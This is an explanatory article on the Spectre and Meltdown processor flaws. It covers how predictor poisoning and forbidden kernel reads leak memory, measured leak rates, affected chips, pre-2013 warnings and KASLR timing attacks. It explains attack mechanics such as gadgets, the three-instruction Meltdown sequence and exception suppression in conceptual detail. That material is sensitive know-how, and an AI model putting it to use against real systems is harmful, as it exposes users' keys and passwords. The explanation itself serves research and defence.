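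The predictor identifies branches imprecisely. According to Horn, the general-purpose predictor on Haswell chips uses only the lowest 31 bits of a branch's address. A specialised predictor for indirect calls uses a few address bits and a compressed record of the last 29 branches the core took. Neither seemed to check which program a branch belonged to. One program can therefore train the predictor, and the core will apply that training when it runs another program.

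The attacker first looks for a *gadget*, a short piece of code in the victim's memory that reads a value and then uses it as an address. The attacker's own program then imitates the branches that lead up to the victim's indirect branch and jumps to the gadget's address. The program doesn't need valid code at that address, because the predictor stores the destination even if the jump raises an exception, which the program can handle.

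The attacker then evicts the branch's true destination from the cache and waits for the victim to reach the branch. The processor follows the false prediction and runs the gadget in the victim's memory with the victim's permissions. When the true destination arrives, the processor discards the gadget's results and continues correctly, but the gadget has already changed the cache.

A useful gadget can be as short as two instructions. Suppose the attacker controls two registers, R1 and R2. The first instruction adds the value stored at the address in R1 to R2, and the second reads memory at the address now in R2. The attacker sets R1 to the address of the secret and R2 to the start of a memory area it can monitor, so the cache line that the second instruction loads depends on the secret.

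This gadget doesn't multiply the value by 256, so a single measurement only narrows it to 64 possibilities. If the value is 84, the read falls in the second line of the area, which covers positions 64 to 127. The attacker can find the exact value by repeating the read with a slightly later starting address each time. At a shift of 44 bytes, the read first reaches the third line, which begins at 128, so the value is 128 − 44 = 84.

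Variant 2 resembles an older technique called return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of the victim's own code. The older technique requires a bug, such as one that lets an input overflow the memory set aside for it. With Spectre, Kocher and colleagues write, "correctly-written software is vulnerable". A programmer who reviews the victim's code won't find a path from the branch to the gadget, because the link exists only in the predictor, where another program put it.

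The chips were also working as specified under the System/360 definition of correctness. Intel (2018) stated in its analysis of the attacks that susceptibility did not imply a processor was "working outside its intended functional specification".

### Poisoned predictions in practice

To measure how reliably one program could misdirect another, Kocher and colleagues wrote a victim program that kept repeating a pattern of 32 indirect jumps. The attacking program copied the first 31 and changed the last. On a Haswell processor, the victim went through the pattern 2.7 million times a second, and the attack misdirected its final jump 99.7% of the time. On a newer Kaby Lake chip, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. When the attacking program stopped or moved to another core, the effect disappeared.

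The researchers then attacked a small Windows program that repeatedly computed a hash, a kind of fingerprint, from a secret key and the contents of a file. They wrote the program themselves but did not adapt it to help the attacker. When it called the Windows function Sleep, two of its registers happened to contain data from the file, which the attacker could write to. The library ntdll.dll, included in both Windows 8 and Windows 10, contained a suitable gadget. The attack read the program's memory at 41 bytes a second, including the time spent correcting errors. This is slow, but fast enough to read a 32-byte key in less than a second.

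Horn used variant 2 from inside a virtual machine to read the memory of its host, the physical computer that runs it. His first attempts worked less than 1% of the time. When he tested two programs with identical code, in which a series of other branches came just before the indirect branch, the success rate rose above 99%. He then worked out how the chip records recent branches by changing one or two address bits at a time to see which ones made a difference.

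The attack on the host began with 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 GiB of memory. In that time the program in the virtual machine located the host's kernel, found where that kernel mapped the virtual machine's memory, and worked out which addresses shared a cache set. Horn expected the preparation time to grow in proportion to the host's memory.

He used the eBPF interpreter in the host's kernel as the gadget. A virtual machine has no legitimate way to call it, but the interpreter's code was in the host's memory, so the processor could run it transiently. He gave it his own instructions, which the kernel had not checked. The attack read the host's memory at about 1,500 bytes a second on the Haswell Xeon. The published paper reports 1,809 bytes a second, with 1.7% of bytes wrong or unreadable.

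Horn needed full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which customers who rent one usually have. The host also had to be running one particular version of Debian's Linux kernel. An attacker would have to adapt the attack to other versions, because the gadgets would be at different addresses.

Researchers are still finding new forms of variant 2. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) targets JIT compilers, which often delete compiled code and write new code in the same place. The processor runs the new code correctly, but its predictor may still contain destinations from the old code, which can make the processor speculatively jump into the middle of the new code. VUSec built two attacks on the Linux kernel this way. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), they leaked 8 bytes a second on an Intel machine, enough to obtain the stored hash of the administrator's password in three to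 five minutes.

### Which processors are affected

Kocher and colleagues found the weakness in every x86 processor they tested, including five generations of Intel chips, from Ivy Bridge to Kaby Lake, and AMD's Ryzen. Their initial tests on ARM-based phone processors from Qualcomm and Samsung also succeeded. Horn demonstrated the basic leak of variant 1 on two other AMD chips and on the ARM processor in a Google phone. His attack from a virtual machine worked only on the Intel chip he tested, though he had put most of his effort into that one.

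Chips with the newer RISC-V architecture have the same problem. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven tested commercial out-of-order RISC-V processors and found that the SiFive P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920 were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). On the C910, they read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes a second.

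Many designs are vulnerable, but an attack written for one chip may fail on another. Kocher and colleagues report that some of their indirect-branch tests worked on Intel's Skylake processors but not on Haswell. AMD's Ryzen appeared to use about the last 9 branches for its predictions, while Haswell used about 29, so an attacker has to imitate a different branch history on each.

### Why hiding the cache changes is not enough

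One possible fix is to stop transient instructions from changing the cache, for example by keeping the lines they fetch in a separate buffer until the instructions retire. Kocher and colleagues argued that this would not be enough, because the cache's state would still affect how quickly transient instructions run.

Suppose a chip has such a buffer, and the attacker again wants to know whether a secret byte is T. This time the attacker loads position 21,504 of array2 into the cache in advance and keeps the other 255 candidates out. The victim transiently reads the secret and looks up the matching position. The lookup takes about 5 cycles if the byte is T and about 200 otherwise. The cache ends up the same either way, but a later transient instruction that depends on the result starts early if the byte is T, and late or not at all if it isn't.

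The attacker can detect that difference if the later instruction uses something that other programs share, such as the connection to main memory or the arithmetic circuits of a core that runs two threads. An attacker who loads half of the remaining candidates each time can identify the byte in eight tests, since 2⁸ = 256.

Secrets can also leak through parts of the processor other than the cache. On some processors, multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others. If a transient multiplication of a secret is occupying the multiplier, a multiplication the program needs may have to wait for a time that depends on the secret. Intel's analysis also mentions branch predictors, the buffers that store recent address translations, and competition for shared resources as possible channels.

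In January 2018 the argument that hiding cache changes would not be enough was mostly theoretical. Kocher and colleagues had not implemented leaks through other channels, because they did not need them on the processors they tested. Horn listed leaks that do not depend on cache timing among his ideas for further research. The argument was still a serious objection to any repair limited to the cache, since an attacker needs only one observable effect that depends on the secret.

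### What the attacker needs

The victim must contain suitable code, or the attacker must be able to put it there. Intel describes variant 1 as relying on a "confused deputy", a program that the attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. Such code may be uncommon. Horn failed to find an exploitable example, and Intel reported that its search of the Linux kernel had turned up only a handful of places that needed protection. Attackers don't need to search for such code if the victim has an interpreter or JIT compiler that runs code they wrote. For variant 2, the gadget can be anywhere in the code available to the victim, and even a very simple Windows program loads several megabytes of shared libraries.

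The attacker also has to interact with the victim. In variant 1 this can mean calling the kernel, sending a file or opening a network connection, as long as the victim uses a number that the attacker supplied. Variant 2 normally requires running code on the same core, because cores don't share their branch predictors. Kocher and colleagues thought the main risk came from attackers who could run code on the victim's processor, but considered network attacks conceivable. According to the encyclopedia article *Spectre (security vulnerability)*, researchers at Graz University of Technology announced NetSpectre in July 2018. It is a remote attack similar to variant 1 that runs no attacker code on the target.

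Horn's attack through eBPF relied on the absence of SMAP, a processor feature that stops the kernel from reading ordinary programs' memory unless it explicitly asks to. Neither of his test machines had SMAP. He did not think the attack required its absence in principle, and the published paper states that attacks are possible without that assumption.

Spectre can't change memory, and it can reveal only memory that the victim may read, so the processor's permission checks don't stop it. Even if a chip never lets an ordinary program's transient instructions read kernel memory, an attacker can still use Spectre to make the kernel's own instructions read it.

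## How does Meltdown read memory it has no permission to read?

In Meltdown, the attacker's program directly reads the secret from a kernel address it has no permission to use, whereas in a Spectre attack the victim's own instructions read the secret. The processor blocks the unauthorized read, but a vulnerable chip first passes the data to the instructions that come next.

### The kernel in every program's map

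The attack works only if the secret has an address in the attacker's own memory map. Operating systems gave nearly everything in memory such an address, because they kept the kernel in every program's map to save time. Looking up an address in the page tables is slow, so the processor caches recent translations in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the operating system switches maps, it has to empty the TLB, and the next reads need fresh lookups. Programs enter the kernel very often, for instance to read a file or receive a network packet, so switching maps each time would slow them down.

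In a 2020 update of their paper, Lipp and colleagues trace the bit that protects the kernel's pages back to VAX/VMS, an operating system that Digital introduced in the 1970s. Chip makers recommended this protection, and operating system designers considered it secure.

On 64-bit Linux, the kernel's map of physical memory began at address 0xffff880000000000 unless the system randomised the starting address. Without randomisation, a password stored 5,000,000 bytes into physical memory had the address 0xffff8800004c4b40 in every program's address space, whichever program the password belonged to. Windows had no single map of this kind, but its kernel pages mapped most of physical memory.

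### Reading a forbidden byte

The attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the machine. The program sets aside a probe array of 256 pages, one for each possible value of a byte, and flushes the array from the cache. A page is 4,096 bytes, so the array takes up one megabyte. The core of the attack is then three instructions:

1. Load a byte from a kernel address into a register.
2. Multiply it by 4,096.
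3. Read the probe array at the resulting position.

Suppose the byte is 84. The processor can translate the kernel address because the kernel is in the program's map, and it fetches the byte. It also finds that the permission bit forbids the read and flags the load, but the flag has no effect until the load comes up for retirement. In the meantime, the second instruction receives 84 and computes 84 × 4,096 = 344,064, and the third loads the line at that position, which is the first line of page 84. When the first load reaches the front of the reorder buffer, the processor raises the exception and discards all three results. The program then times one read on each of the 256 pages, and only the read on page 84 is fast.

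An exception of this kind normally ends the program, but Lipp and colleagues describe several ways around that. The program can start a second copy of itself, which makes the forbidden read and crashes while the first copy does the timing. It can also register a handler that takes over after the exception. Another method uses Intel's transactional memory, which groups instructions so that either all take effect or none do. If an instruction in the group fails, the processor undoes the whole group without raising an exception, which is much faster than having the kernel handle one. The program can also put the forbidden read behind a branch that the processor guesses wrongly, so that the load never retires.

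Timing reads of the 256 pages took up nearly all of the attack's running time, so Lipp and colleagues changed the transient instructions to pick out one bit of the secret at a time. Each bit needs only one timed read, so a whole byte needs eight.

### The race and its false zeros

The attack succeeds only if the third instruction starts before the processor raises the exception and receives the real byte. Often it receives a zero instead. Lipp and colleagues suggest that the failed permission check may zero out the data, or that the processor may continue with a placeholder because the data hasn't arrived yet.

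Google's Project Zero observed something similar. Its report to the chip makers, reproduced in Exploit-DB's *Multiple CPUs* (2018), describes three outcomes on two Intel chips:

- If the address is not in the map at all, the instructions that depend on the load don't run.
- If the address is in the map but its data is not sufficiently cached, the dependent instructions run with zeros.
- If the data is sufficiently cached, they run with the real data.

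This pattern favours the placeholder explanation, since the permission bit is the same in the second and third cases. It doesn't settle the matter, because the permission check might finish first when the data is slow to arrive. Horn believed that the data had to be in the nearest cache. Lipp and colleagues tested this by flushing a value and having a different core reload it, so that it was not in the attacking core's nearest cache. The attack still read the value, but more slowly. They suspected that the attack itself pulls data into the cache. According to MIT course notes, only Intel's designers know why the attack works or fails in a given case.

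The attacker can't distinguish a false zero from a real one by timing, because page 0 is fast in both cases. Lipp and colleagues therefore added a fourth instruction that jumps back to the load whenever the result is zero. The loop runs until the load returns another value or the exception arrives. It adds almost no time, since the exception would have arrived at the same moment without it. If none of the other 255 pages is fast, the program treats the byte as a real zero.

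On a Core i5-6200U, the unoptimised attack returned false zeros in 5.25% of reads on average, and the retry loop cut this to 0.67%. On a Core i7-8700K, the rate was 1.78%, and transactional memory reduced it to 0.008%. Reading one bit at a time makes false zeros harder to detect, because about half of all real bits are zero but few real bytes are. Lipp and colleagues accepted this because the error rates were small.

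### How fast Meltdown reads

The headline figure in the paper is 3.2 to 503 kilobytes a second, though some of its own measurements are higher. The speed depends mostly on where the data is when the attack begins. All of these results used transactional memory:

| Location of the data | Processor | Average rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cache | Core i7-8700K | 552 KB/s | 0.009% |
| Nearest cache | Core i7-6700K | 516 KB/s | 0.003% |
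| Nearest cache | Xeon E5-1630 | 466 KB/s | 11.6% |
| Third-level cache | Core i7-6700K | 12.4 KB/s | 0.02% at best |
| Main memory | most systems | under 10 bytes/s | not given |
| Main memory, with prefetching | not given | 3.2 KB/s | not given |

A slower version of the attack read 137 kilobytes a second without errors. In the last row, prefetching means that other threads, or the processor's own prefetcher, fetch the target and the memory around it at the right moment.

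Most of a computer's memory is not in any cache at a given time, so an attacker who wants all of it is mostly limited to the speed in the last row. At 3.2 kilobytes a second, reading 8 gigabytes would take about a month. An attacker can save time by using the kernel's own records to find the useful data. Lipp and colleagues demonstrated this on VeraCrypt, a disk encryption program that keeps the key in memory while it runs. Linux keeps a linked list of running programs, with each program's name and the location of its page tables. The attack follows that list to VeraCrypt and then needs to read only VeraCrypt's memory.

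Randomising the kernel's addresses, a defence known as KASLR, delays the attack only briefly. On a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, the map of physical memory is at least 8 gigabytes long, so an attacker who tests addresses 8 gigabytes apart will hit it. This takes at most 128 tries, which can be done in seconds.

The attack worked on Linux versions from 2.6.32 to 4.13.0, on Windows 10 and on an Android phone. On an Ubuntu machine, it recovered passwords from Firefox's password manager. It also worked from inside containers, which are isolated environments that share one kernel. Cheaper hosting companies use containers to separate their customers, but a program in one container could read the memory of all the others. Full virtual machines gave better protection, since each has its own kernel and its map doesn't include the host's memory. Lipp and colleagues ran the attack in rented virtual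 machines at Amazon and DigitalOcean but, for ethical reasons, did not try to read other customers' data.

### Which processors are vulnerable

Lipp and colleagues reproduced Meltdown on eleven Intel chips, two of them in the cloud, and on one Samsung phone chip. The oldest was a Celeron G540 from 2011. They refer to Intel designs "since 2010".

The much earlier date in news reports, 1995, came from the researchers' website for the two attacks, *Meltdown and Spectre*. They wrote there that every Intel processor with out-of-order execution was "potentially affected", which they took to mean effectively every processor since 1995 except the Itanium line and Atom chips from before 2013. They also wrote that their successful tests went back only to 2011. TechRepublic repeated the 1995 date and kept the word "potentially", which is easy to overlook.

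Out-of-order execution alone does not make a chip vulnerable. When Lipp and colleagues repeated their short demonstration of a discarded read on AMD and ARM chips, the read left its line in the cache there too. But the full attack failed on every AMD chip they tried, and on every ARM-based chip except Samsung's. A vulnerable processor must also pass on the forbidden data before it acts on the permission check, and testing is needed to determine whether the Pentium Pro and its successors did so.

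Few people have run such tests on older chips. The oldest Intel design on WikiChip's list of chips it could verify as vulnerable is Nehalem, introduced in 2008. A member of VOGONS, a forum for owners of old computers, reported that Intel's own list also began with the first Core i3, i5 and i7 chips, which belong to that generation. The poster added that Intel might not have bothered to list older ones.

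Later in the same VOGONS thread, two members posted results from a checking program that marked a Pentium III and a Pentium 4 as "vulnerable". Other members noted that the program only looks for an unpatched kernel. It never tries to read kernel memory, so its results don't show whether the chips themselves are vulnerable. The thread also quotes someone who ran a Spectre test on an old Core 2 Quad. The test crashed until he replaced its timing instructions with a counting loop, and then it recovered about half of the target data. A test may therefore fail on an old chip only because it was written for newer ones.

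In February 2018, Alan Cox, a longtime Linux developer, answered a question about the Pentium II and III on the Linux kernel mailing list. He said it was reasonably easy to show that a processor was vulnerable but much harder to prove that it wasn't, and that as far as he knew nobody had fully evaluated processors that old. Hardly anyone still used them for serious work, so he thought evaluating them would bring almost no benefit.

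The evidence therefore suggests that the Meltdown flaw was about nine years old when it was disclosed. Whether it dates back to 1995 is unknown. It is easier to explain how the flaw went unnoticed for nine years than for more than twenty.

The table below covers non-Intel processors. Entries with no test in the last column come from the 2020 list by Lipp and colleagues.

| Design | Result | Test or source |
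|---|---|---|
| AMD processors | not vulnerable | attacks by Lipp and colleagues and by Project Zero failed |
| Samsung Exynos M1 | vulnerable | Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory |
| ARM Cortex-A53 | not known to be vulnerable | the attack failed on the phone that had the Exynos M1 |
| ARM Cortex-A75 | vulnerable | ARM's own analysis |
| ARM Cortex-A15, A57 and A72 | leak protected registers, not memory | ARM's own analysis |
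| Some Apple cores, most VIA chips | vulnerable | |
| IBM Power, and IBM z10 to z14 mainframes | vulnerable | |
| Itanium, SPARC V9 | not vulnerable | |

### How Meltdown differs from Spectre

Giner (2024), in *Side-Channel Security*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, attributes Meltdown to a permission check that runs in parallel with the load, and Spectre to speculation past branches. Meltdown can use a wrongly predicted branch to avoid the exception, but it doesn't need one. A processor that predicted every branch correctly could still be vulnerable to Meltdown, but not to variants 1 and 2 of Spectre.

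Meltdown is also much easier to use. An attacker doesn't need to find a gadget in the victim's code or imitate its branches, and the same attack program works against any unpatched system with a vulnerable chip. Constant-time code offers no protection. It hides which addresses a program uses, but Meltdown reads the key itself from memory, even when the program that owns the key isn't running.

Meltdown is easier to repair than Spectre. KAISER, an operating system change that researchers had designed for another purpose, removes almost all kernel memory from a program's memory map while the program runs, so the attack has almost nothing to read. The processor could also finish the permission check before it fetches the data, but Lipp and colleagues expected this to slow every memory access. They preferred a fixed split, with the kernel in the upper half of the address range and programs in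 the lower half, so that the processor could tell from the address alone whether a read is forbidden.

A narrower repair is to let the processor fetch the data early but never forward it when the permission check fails. When Meltdown loses its race, the dependent instructions get a zero and the attacker learns nothing. A chip that supplied a zero after every forbidden read would defeat the attack at no loss to correct programs, because a forbidden read never gives them a usable result.

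This kind of repair doesn't work for Spectre, because the victim program is allowed to read the secret and the permission check passes. The processor would have to withhold data that the program is allowed to read until the branch prediction is confirmed. Doing so every time would lose much of the speed gained from speculation.

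## Which warnings came before 2013, and how far did each get?

Most of what an attacker needs to know for Spectre or Meltdown was in print before 2013. The attacker has to know that discarded instructions change the cache, that timing reveals the change, and that the discarded instructions can work on a secret the attacker isn't allowed to read. The cache attacks of 2005 showed that timing reveals changes in the cache. Other researchers and Intel had published parts of the rest, beginning in 1995, before the Pentium Pro went on sale.

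### A security review of Intel's processors

In May 1995, three months after Intel presented the P6, Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995), in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, assessed Intel's PC processors as a basis for secure systems. They did the work for a US National Security Agency programme that evaluated the security of commercial products. They found that some features worked as Intel intended but could have unexpected results in a secure system, and that some versions of the chips had reported errors that made them a poor choice for such a system.

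Sibert and colleagues warned of a covert timing channel through the cache and the TLB, the store of recent address translations. To use the TLB, a sender reads from many pages, which pushes out the receiver's translations, and the receiver detects that its reads have become slower. On a computer that holds both classified and unclassified files, a hostile program with access to the classified ones could use such a channel to pass their contents to a cooperating program without that access.

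One entry in the paper's list of security flaws looks closer to Meltdown. On some chips, prefetching, which reads instructions from memory before the program gets to them, "may fetch otherwise inaccessible instructions in Virtual 8086 mode". This mode lets an operating system run old DOS programs under its control. The processor could therefore fetch instructions that the program had no right to reach. Dave B (2018) quoted the entry from a podcast's notes in *Speculation & meldown. Nothing new!*, a post to a FreeBSD mailing list. The notes trace the entry to a 1992 paper.

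The title of that post overstates the resemblance. In Meltdown, the processor passes forbidden data to further instructions, which encode it in the cache. The flaw in the 1995 list concerns instructions instead of data, and the entry doesn't mention any way for the program to find out what the processor had fetched. The newest chip Sibert and colleagues could cover, the Pentium, also executed instructions in order, so it gave an attacker very little discarded work to exploit.

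Their general argument has held up better. They argued that evaluators scrutinised software protection mechanisms far more than hardware ones, and that this became harder to justify as hardware grew more complex. For example, an operating system that checks every file request still depends on the processor to enforce permission bits.

Part of the difficulty was that outsiders had little information. In April 1996, a post to the cypherpunks mailing list described the paper from memory. The poster recalled that some byte sequences stopped the processor, and that Intel had released fewer bug reports for each successive model and none for the Pentium. Sibert and his co-authors had apparently wondered whether Intel considered the reports confidential. This second-hand account is compatible with the Pentium Pro manual, in which Intel (1996) warned that the chip might contain "design defects or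 errors known as errata" and offered the current list on request.

Intel and AMD later published lists of errata, which are departures from a chip's specification. These lists would not have exposed Spectre because, by Intel's account, the affected chips worked as specified.

Sibert, Porras and Lindell repeated the argument a year later in a journal article, *An analysis of the Intel 80×86 security architecture and implementations* (1996). The timing channels they had warned about stayed open. More than twenty years after the first paper, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) found that flushing the TLB on Intel processors did nothing to mitigate TLB-based attacks, although many people had believed it would help. Flushing all the hardware caches didn't fully close the cache channels on Intel or ARM either.

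The early warnings drew attention again in January 2018. Hackaday reported that Trammell Hudson had found a paper from the early 1990s about the danger of fetching information into the cache across privilege boundaries. Hackaday doesn't name the paper, so it may or may not be this one.

### Implicit caching

Intel described *implicit caching* in its manuals for system programmers, in which a processor can cache memory that "may never have been accessed in the normal von Neumann sequence", meaning the step-by-step order in which a programmer imagines the program running. Intel attributes this to prefetching, branch prediction and the handling of TLB misses on the P6 and later processors.

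Intel described this as an extension of how its older chips behaved, since software on the 386, 486 and Pentium couldn't predict exactly which instructions the processor would prefetch. The passage appears in Pentium 4-era editions of the manual, well before anyone attacked speculative execution.

Intel's warning was about correctness. Its example is an operating system that moves a page. The address F000 (in hexadecimal) currently leads to physical address B000, and the system wants it to lead to A000:

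1. Empty the TLB.
2. Change the page-table entry for F000 from B000 to A000.
3. Read from F000.

On the P6 and its successors, the read can return the value at B000 instead of the value at A000, which a programmer would expect from the official order. After step 1 has emptied the TLB, the processor may translate F000 for the read while the old entry is still in place, and the outdated translation then stays in the TLB. Emptying the TLB again between the change and the read prevents this.

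The same problem arises with memory that something other than the processor can change. If a device writes to a memory board and the processor's circuits don't detect it, a line that the processor cached early may be out of date. Intel told operating system developers to clear the cache explicitly in such cases.

Intel provided a memory type called strong uncacheable for hardware devices that a program controls through memory addresses. The processor performs all accesses to this memory in program order and makes no speculative ones. Reading from a device can have an effect, such as removing the next character from a queue, and a speculative read that the processor later discarded would lose that character. Intel advised against using this type for ordinary memory because it greatly reduces performance. In its reference entry for *PREFETCHh*, an instruction that asks the processor to load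 data early, Intel confirms that processors are free to "speculatively fetch and cache data" from the ordinary memory types.

The manuals therefore showed that speculation leaves lines in the cache. Intel warned only about outdated lines and translations, since an accurate copy never gives a program a wrong value. Intel did not warn that the address of an accurate line might depend on a secret, in which case the line's presence in the cache reveals the secret.

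### A covert channel through Itanium's speculative loads

Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee, computer engineers at Princeton, treated speculation as a security problem. In *Covert and Side Channels Due to Processor Architecture* (2006), they examined whether programs could communicate through several features that speed up processors, including the speculative load on Intel's Itanium, which had a different architecture from Intel's PC processors.

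On the P6, the hardware decides when to run a load early, while on the Itanium the compiler decides, using a special instruction. If a program needs a value from memory only when it takes a certain branch, the compiler can move the load above the branch so that the value is ready in time. An invalid load shouldn't raise an exception if the program never takes that branch, so the processor instead sets a flag on the register that should have received the value. If the program does need the value, it first runs a check instruction, which jumps to repair code if the flag is set.

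The P6 also postpones exceptions, as Meltdown later showed, but it keeps its flag in the reorder buffer, where programs can't see it. The Itanium's flag is part of the architecture, so any program can test it. Normally the operating system handles a failed access without telling the program what went wrong, but the flag gives the program some of that information directly.

In Wang and Lee's channel, the sender influences whether the receiver's speculative load succeeds, and the receiver reads one bit per load from the flag. They estimated its capacity at about 200 kilobits a second, one-sixteenth that of Percival's cache channel from the year before. They also described a channel through the arithmetic units that two threads on one core share, at about 500 kilobits a second.

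Wang and Lee's speculation channel differs from Spectre in two ways. It passes information through a flag that the Itanium's designers meant programs to see, rather than through traces left by discarded instructions. It also needs a cooperating sender. In conventional research on covert channels, the sender already has the data, and the problem is only how to get it out. In a Meltdown attack, the discarded instructions are the sender, and they have the data only because the processor briefly lets them use it. The program's later instructions, which do take effect, are the receiver. Wang and Lee had no way to obtain data that the sender was not entitled to read.

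Because a covert channel only carries data out, researchers tended to judge it by its speed. In 2011, Xu and colleagues measured channels through the second-level cache between virtual machines and concluded that the harm from stolen data was quite limited because the channels were slow. Speed was a reasonable measure of the danger when the sender had to be a hostile program already inside the victim's system, but it is much less useful when the sender is the victim's own code, or a forbidden load, and the attacker wants only a 32-byte key.

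### Recovering keys from the branch predictor

The P6 and its successors keep the destinations of recent branches in a *branch target buffer*, which works much like a small cache. Programs that run on the same core share it. In 2006, Onur Acıiçmez, Çetin Kaya Koç and Jean-Pierre Seifert described four attacks on it, all of which needed many measurements under the same key. Their *On the Power of Simple Branch Prediction Analysis*, presented in March 2007, described a version that needed only one signature. Like Percival, they attacked RSA on a processor that runs two threads at once.

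The signing program they attacked has a branch that depends on each bit of the secret exponent. A spy program runs beside it on the same core:

1. The spy runs a fixed series of branches, which fill the places in the buffer that the signing program's branch would use.
2. The signing program reaches its branch. The buffer has no destination for it, so the processor guesses that the program won't take the branch.
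3. If the program does take it, the processor has guessed wrong. It stores the destination, which pushes out one of the spy's entries. If the program doesn't take it, the buffer stays the same.
4. The spy runs its branches again and times them. A slow round means that the signing program took its branch.

Suppose the program takes the branch when the bit is 1. The exponent 13 is 1101 in binary. The attacker knows the leading bit is 1, and the spy's next three rounds are slow, fast and slow, which gives 101.

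In the 2006 version the difference between slow and fast was only about 20 cycles, and the researchers had to average many runs to see it. They suspected the Pentium 4's design, which has two branch target buffers, one with 4,096 entries and one with 512. A short series of branches might not clear the victim's entry from both. A longer series solved this and also increased the difference to about 1,000 cycles. When the spy reruns the branch it has lost, the processor stores it again and pushes out another of the spy's branches, which causes another wrong guess, and so on through the series.

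Results still varied a lot between runs because other programs were using the machine. Acıiçmez and his colleagues therefore attacked the same 512-bit key ten times, expecting at least one run to have little interference. The best run directly revealed 508 of the 512 bits.

The experiment was easier than an attack on real software. It used a simplified version of OpenSSL's RSA code that handled one exponent bit at a time instead of several and did not split the calculation in two. The key was also half the length of the one Percival attacked.

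The result still undermined two common defences. The first randomises the calculation, for example by *blinding*, which disguises each message with a random number before signing it. This defeats attackers who compare timings across many signatures, but Acıiçmez and colleagues needed only one signature. The second balances the work, so that the program does one squaring and one multiplication whether the bit is 0 or 1. The total time no longer depends on the bit, but the program still branches on it, and the buffer records which way it went.

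The spy in this attack also comes close to Spectre. When it clears the buffer, the processor guesses "not taken" for the other program's branch, which is wrong whenever that program takes the branch. Acıiçmez and his co-authors knew that the processor runs instructions after a wrong guess and then discards them. Their spy could therefore make another program briefly run the wrong instructions, which is how a Spectre attack begins. The 2007 spy could impose only this one guess, whereas Variant 2 later let the attacker choose where the victim jumps.

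They used the wrong guess only as a delay that the spy could time, and did not examine what the discarded instructions had loaded. In their background section, they assume that sharing parts of a processor doesn't allow "a direct reading" of another program's data, because memory protection strictly separates the two programs, and that a spy could therefore learn only about the victim's behaviour. Nearly everyone working on these attacks shared this assumption, and it was true of every attack anyone had demonstrated.

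In November 2006, The Register reported that the attack made code breaking feasible on ordinary PCs. According to the book chapter *Microarchitectural Attacks and Countermeasures*, work of this kind grew into its own research area, microarchitectural analysis. Its practical lesson for programmers was to write constant-time code, as Percival had already recommended.

Programs continued to share the processor's branch predictor. Evtyushkin, Ponomarev and Abu-Ghazaleh, in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channels Through Branch Predictors*, later built channels through it on real machines, including one that uses what a program leaves in the predictor after it has finished running. In December 2016, Ge and colleagues reported that recent Intel processors still offered no effective way to clear the predictor's state. Operating systems therefore had no good way to stop one program from influencing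 another's predictions, and Horn's variant 2 attacks relied on this a year later.

| Work | Year | Pieces in hand | Piece missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibert and colleagues | 1995 | timing channels through the cache and TLB; a processor that fetches instructions a program may not reach | a way to learn the contents of what the processor fetched |
| Intel's manuals | Pentium 4 years | speculation leaves lines in the cache | the idea that a line's address can depend on a secret |
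| Wang and Lee | 2006 | speculative loads as a channel between programs | access to data that the sender may not read |
| Acıiçmez and colleagues | 2006–2007 | a shared predictor; wrong guesses that one program causes in another | a look at what the discarded instructions load |

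## What did attacks on kernel address randomisation show between 2013 and 2016?

Between 2013 and 2016, several research groups trying to locate the kernel in memory found that Intel processors carry out much of a forbidden read before blocking it. None of their attacks read the contents of kernel memory.

### Why attackers want the kernel's address

Suppose a kernel bug lets an attacker choose where the kernel jumps next. The attacker can't simply make it jump to their own code, because modern processors won't execute memory marked as data, and a feature called SMEP stops the kernel from running code in a program's own pages. The attacker therefore has to reuse code already in the kernel. On Linux, according to the conference slides *DrK* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2016), the usual aim is to call two kernel functions that together give the attacker's program administrator rights. The attacker needs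 to know the addresses of those functions to call them.

KASLR (kernel address space layout randomisation) hides the kernel's addresses by loading the kernel at a different address each time the machine starts. Microsoft introduced it with Windows Vista in 2007, Apple added it to OS X in 2012, and Linux has offered it as an option since 2014. In the Linux version that Jang and his co-authors attacked, the kernel could start anywhere in a range of 1 GB, in steps of 16 MB, which gives 1,024 / 16 = 64 possible positions. The kernel moves as a block, so one known address reveals all the others.

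A wrong guess among the 64 possible positions normally crashes the machine, so an attacker gets one attempt, with about a 1.6% chance of success. An ordinary program can't check a guess by reading the address, because the read raises an exception whether or not the kernel is there. KASLR therefore depended on programs being unable to tell these two cases apart.

### Timing two exceptions in a row

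They take different amounts of time, as Hund, Willems and Holz (2013), in *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR*, showed with an attack they called *double page fault*:

1. The program reads a kernel address. The processor raises an exception, and the operating system passes it on to the program's own handler.
2. The program reads the same address again and times how long the second exception takes to arrive.
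3. A faster second exception means that there is a page at that address.

The difference comes from the TLB. If the page exists, an Intel processor translates the address and stores the translation in the TLB before rejecting the read because of the permission bit. A second attempt can then reuse the translation. If the page does not exist, the processor has no translation to store and must search the page tables again on the second attempt.

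An exception took about 5,000 cycles on one test machine, and the saving was only about 1% of that. Hund and colleagues therefore probed the whole kernel range 8 to 32 times and kept the fastest time for each page. On three Intel chips and a virtual machine, they classified 94.9% to 99.7% of pages correctly in 17 to 73 seconds.

The result is a map that shows which pages exist but not what they contain. The researchers used the gaps to identify the contents. Windows frees the memory that holds a driver's start-up code once the driver is running, and it moves some rarely used pages out to disk, so each driver leaves a recognisable pattern of present and missing pages. On one machine, they located 21 of 141 drivers from these patterns without a mistake. Those 21 contained more than 7 megabytes of code, easily enough to build an attack from.

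The double page fault attack failed on the one AMD processor Hund and colleagues tested, an Athlon II, which never stored a translation when the permission check failed. They suggested that other chip makers could copy this behaviour. Two other attacks in the same paper did work on the Athlon. In one, the program makes a system call (a request to the kernel), then jumps to a kernel address and times the exception. A fast exception means the address is close to code the kernel has just used. This attack can find a particular driver, but a full search on one Intel chip took about 13 minutes.

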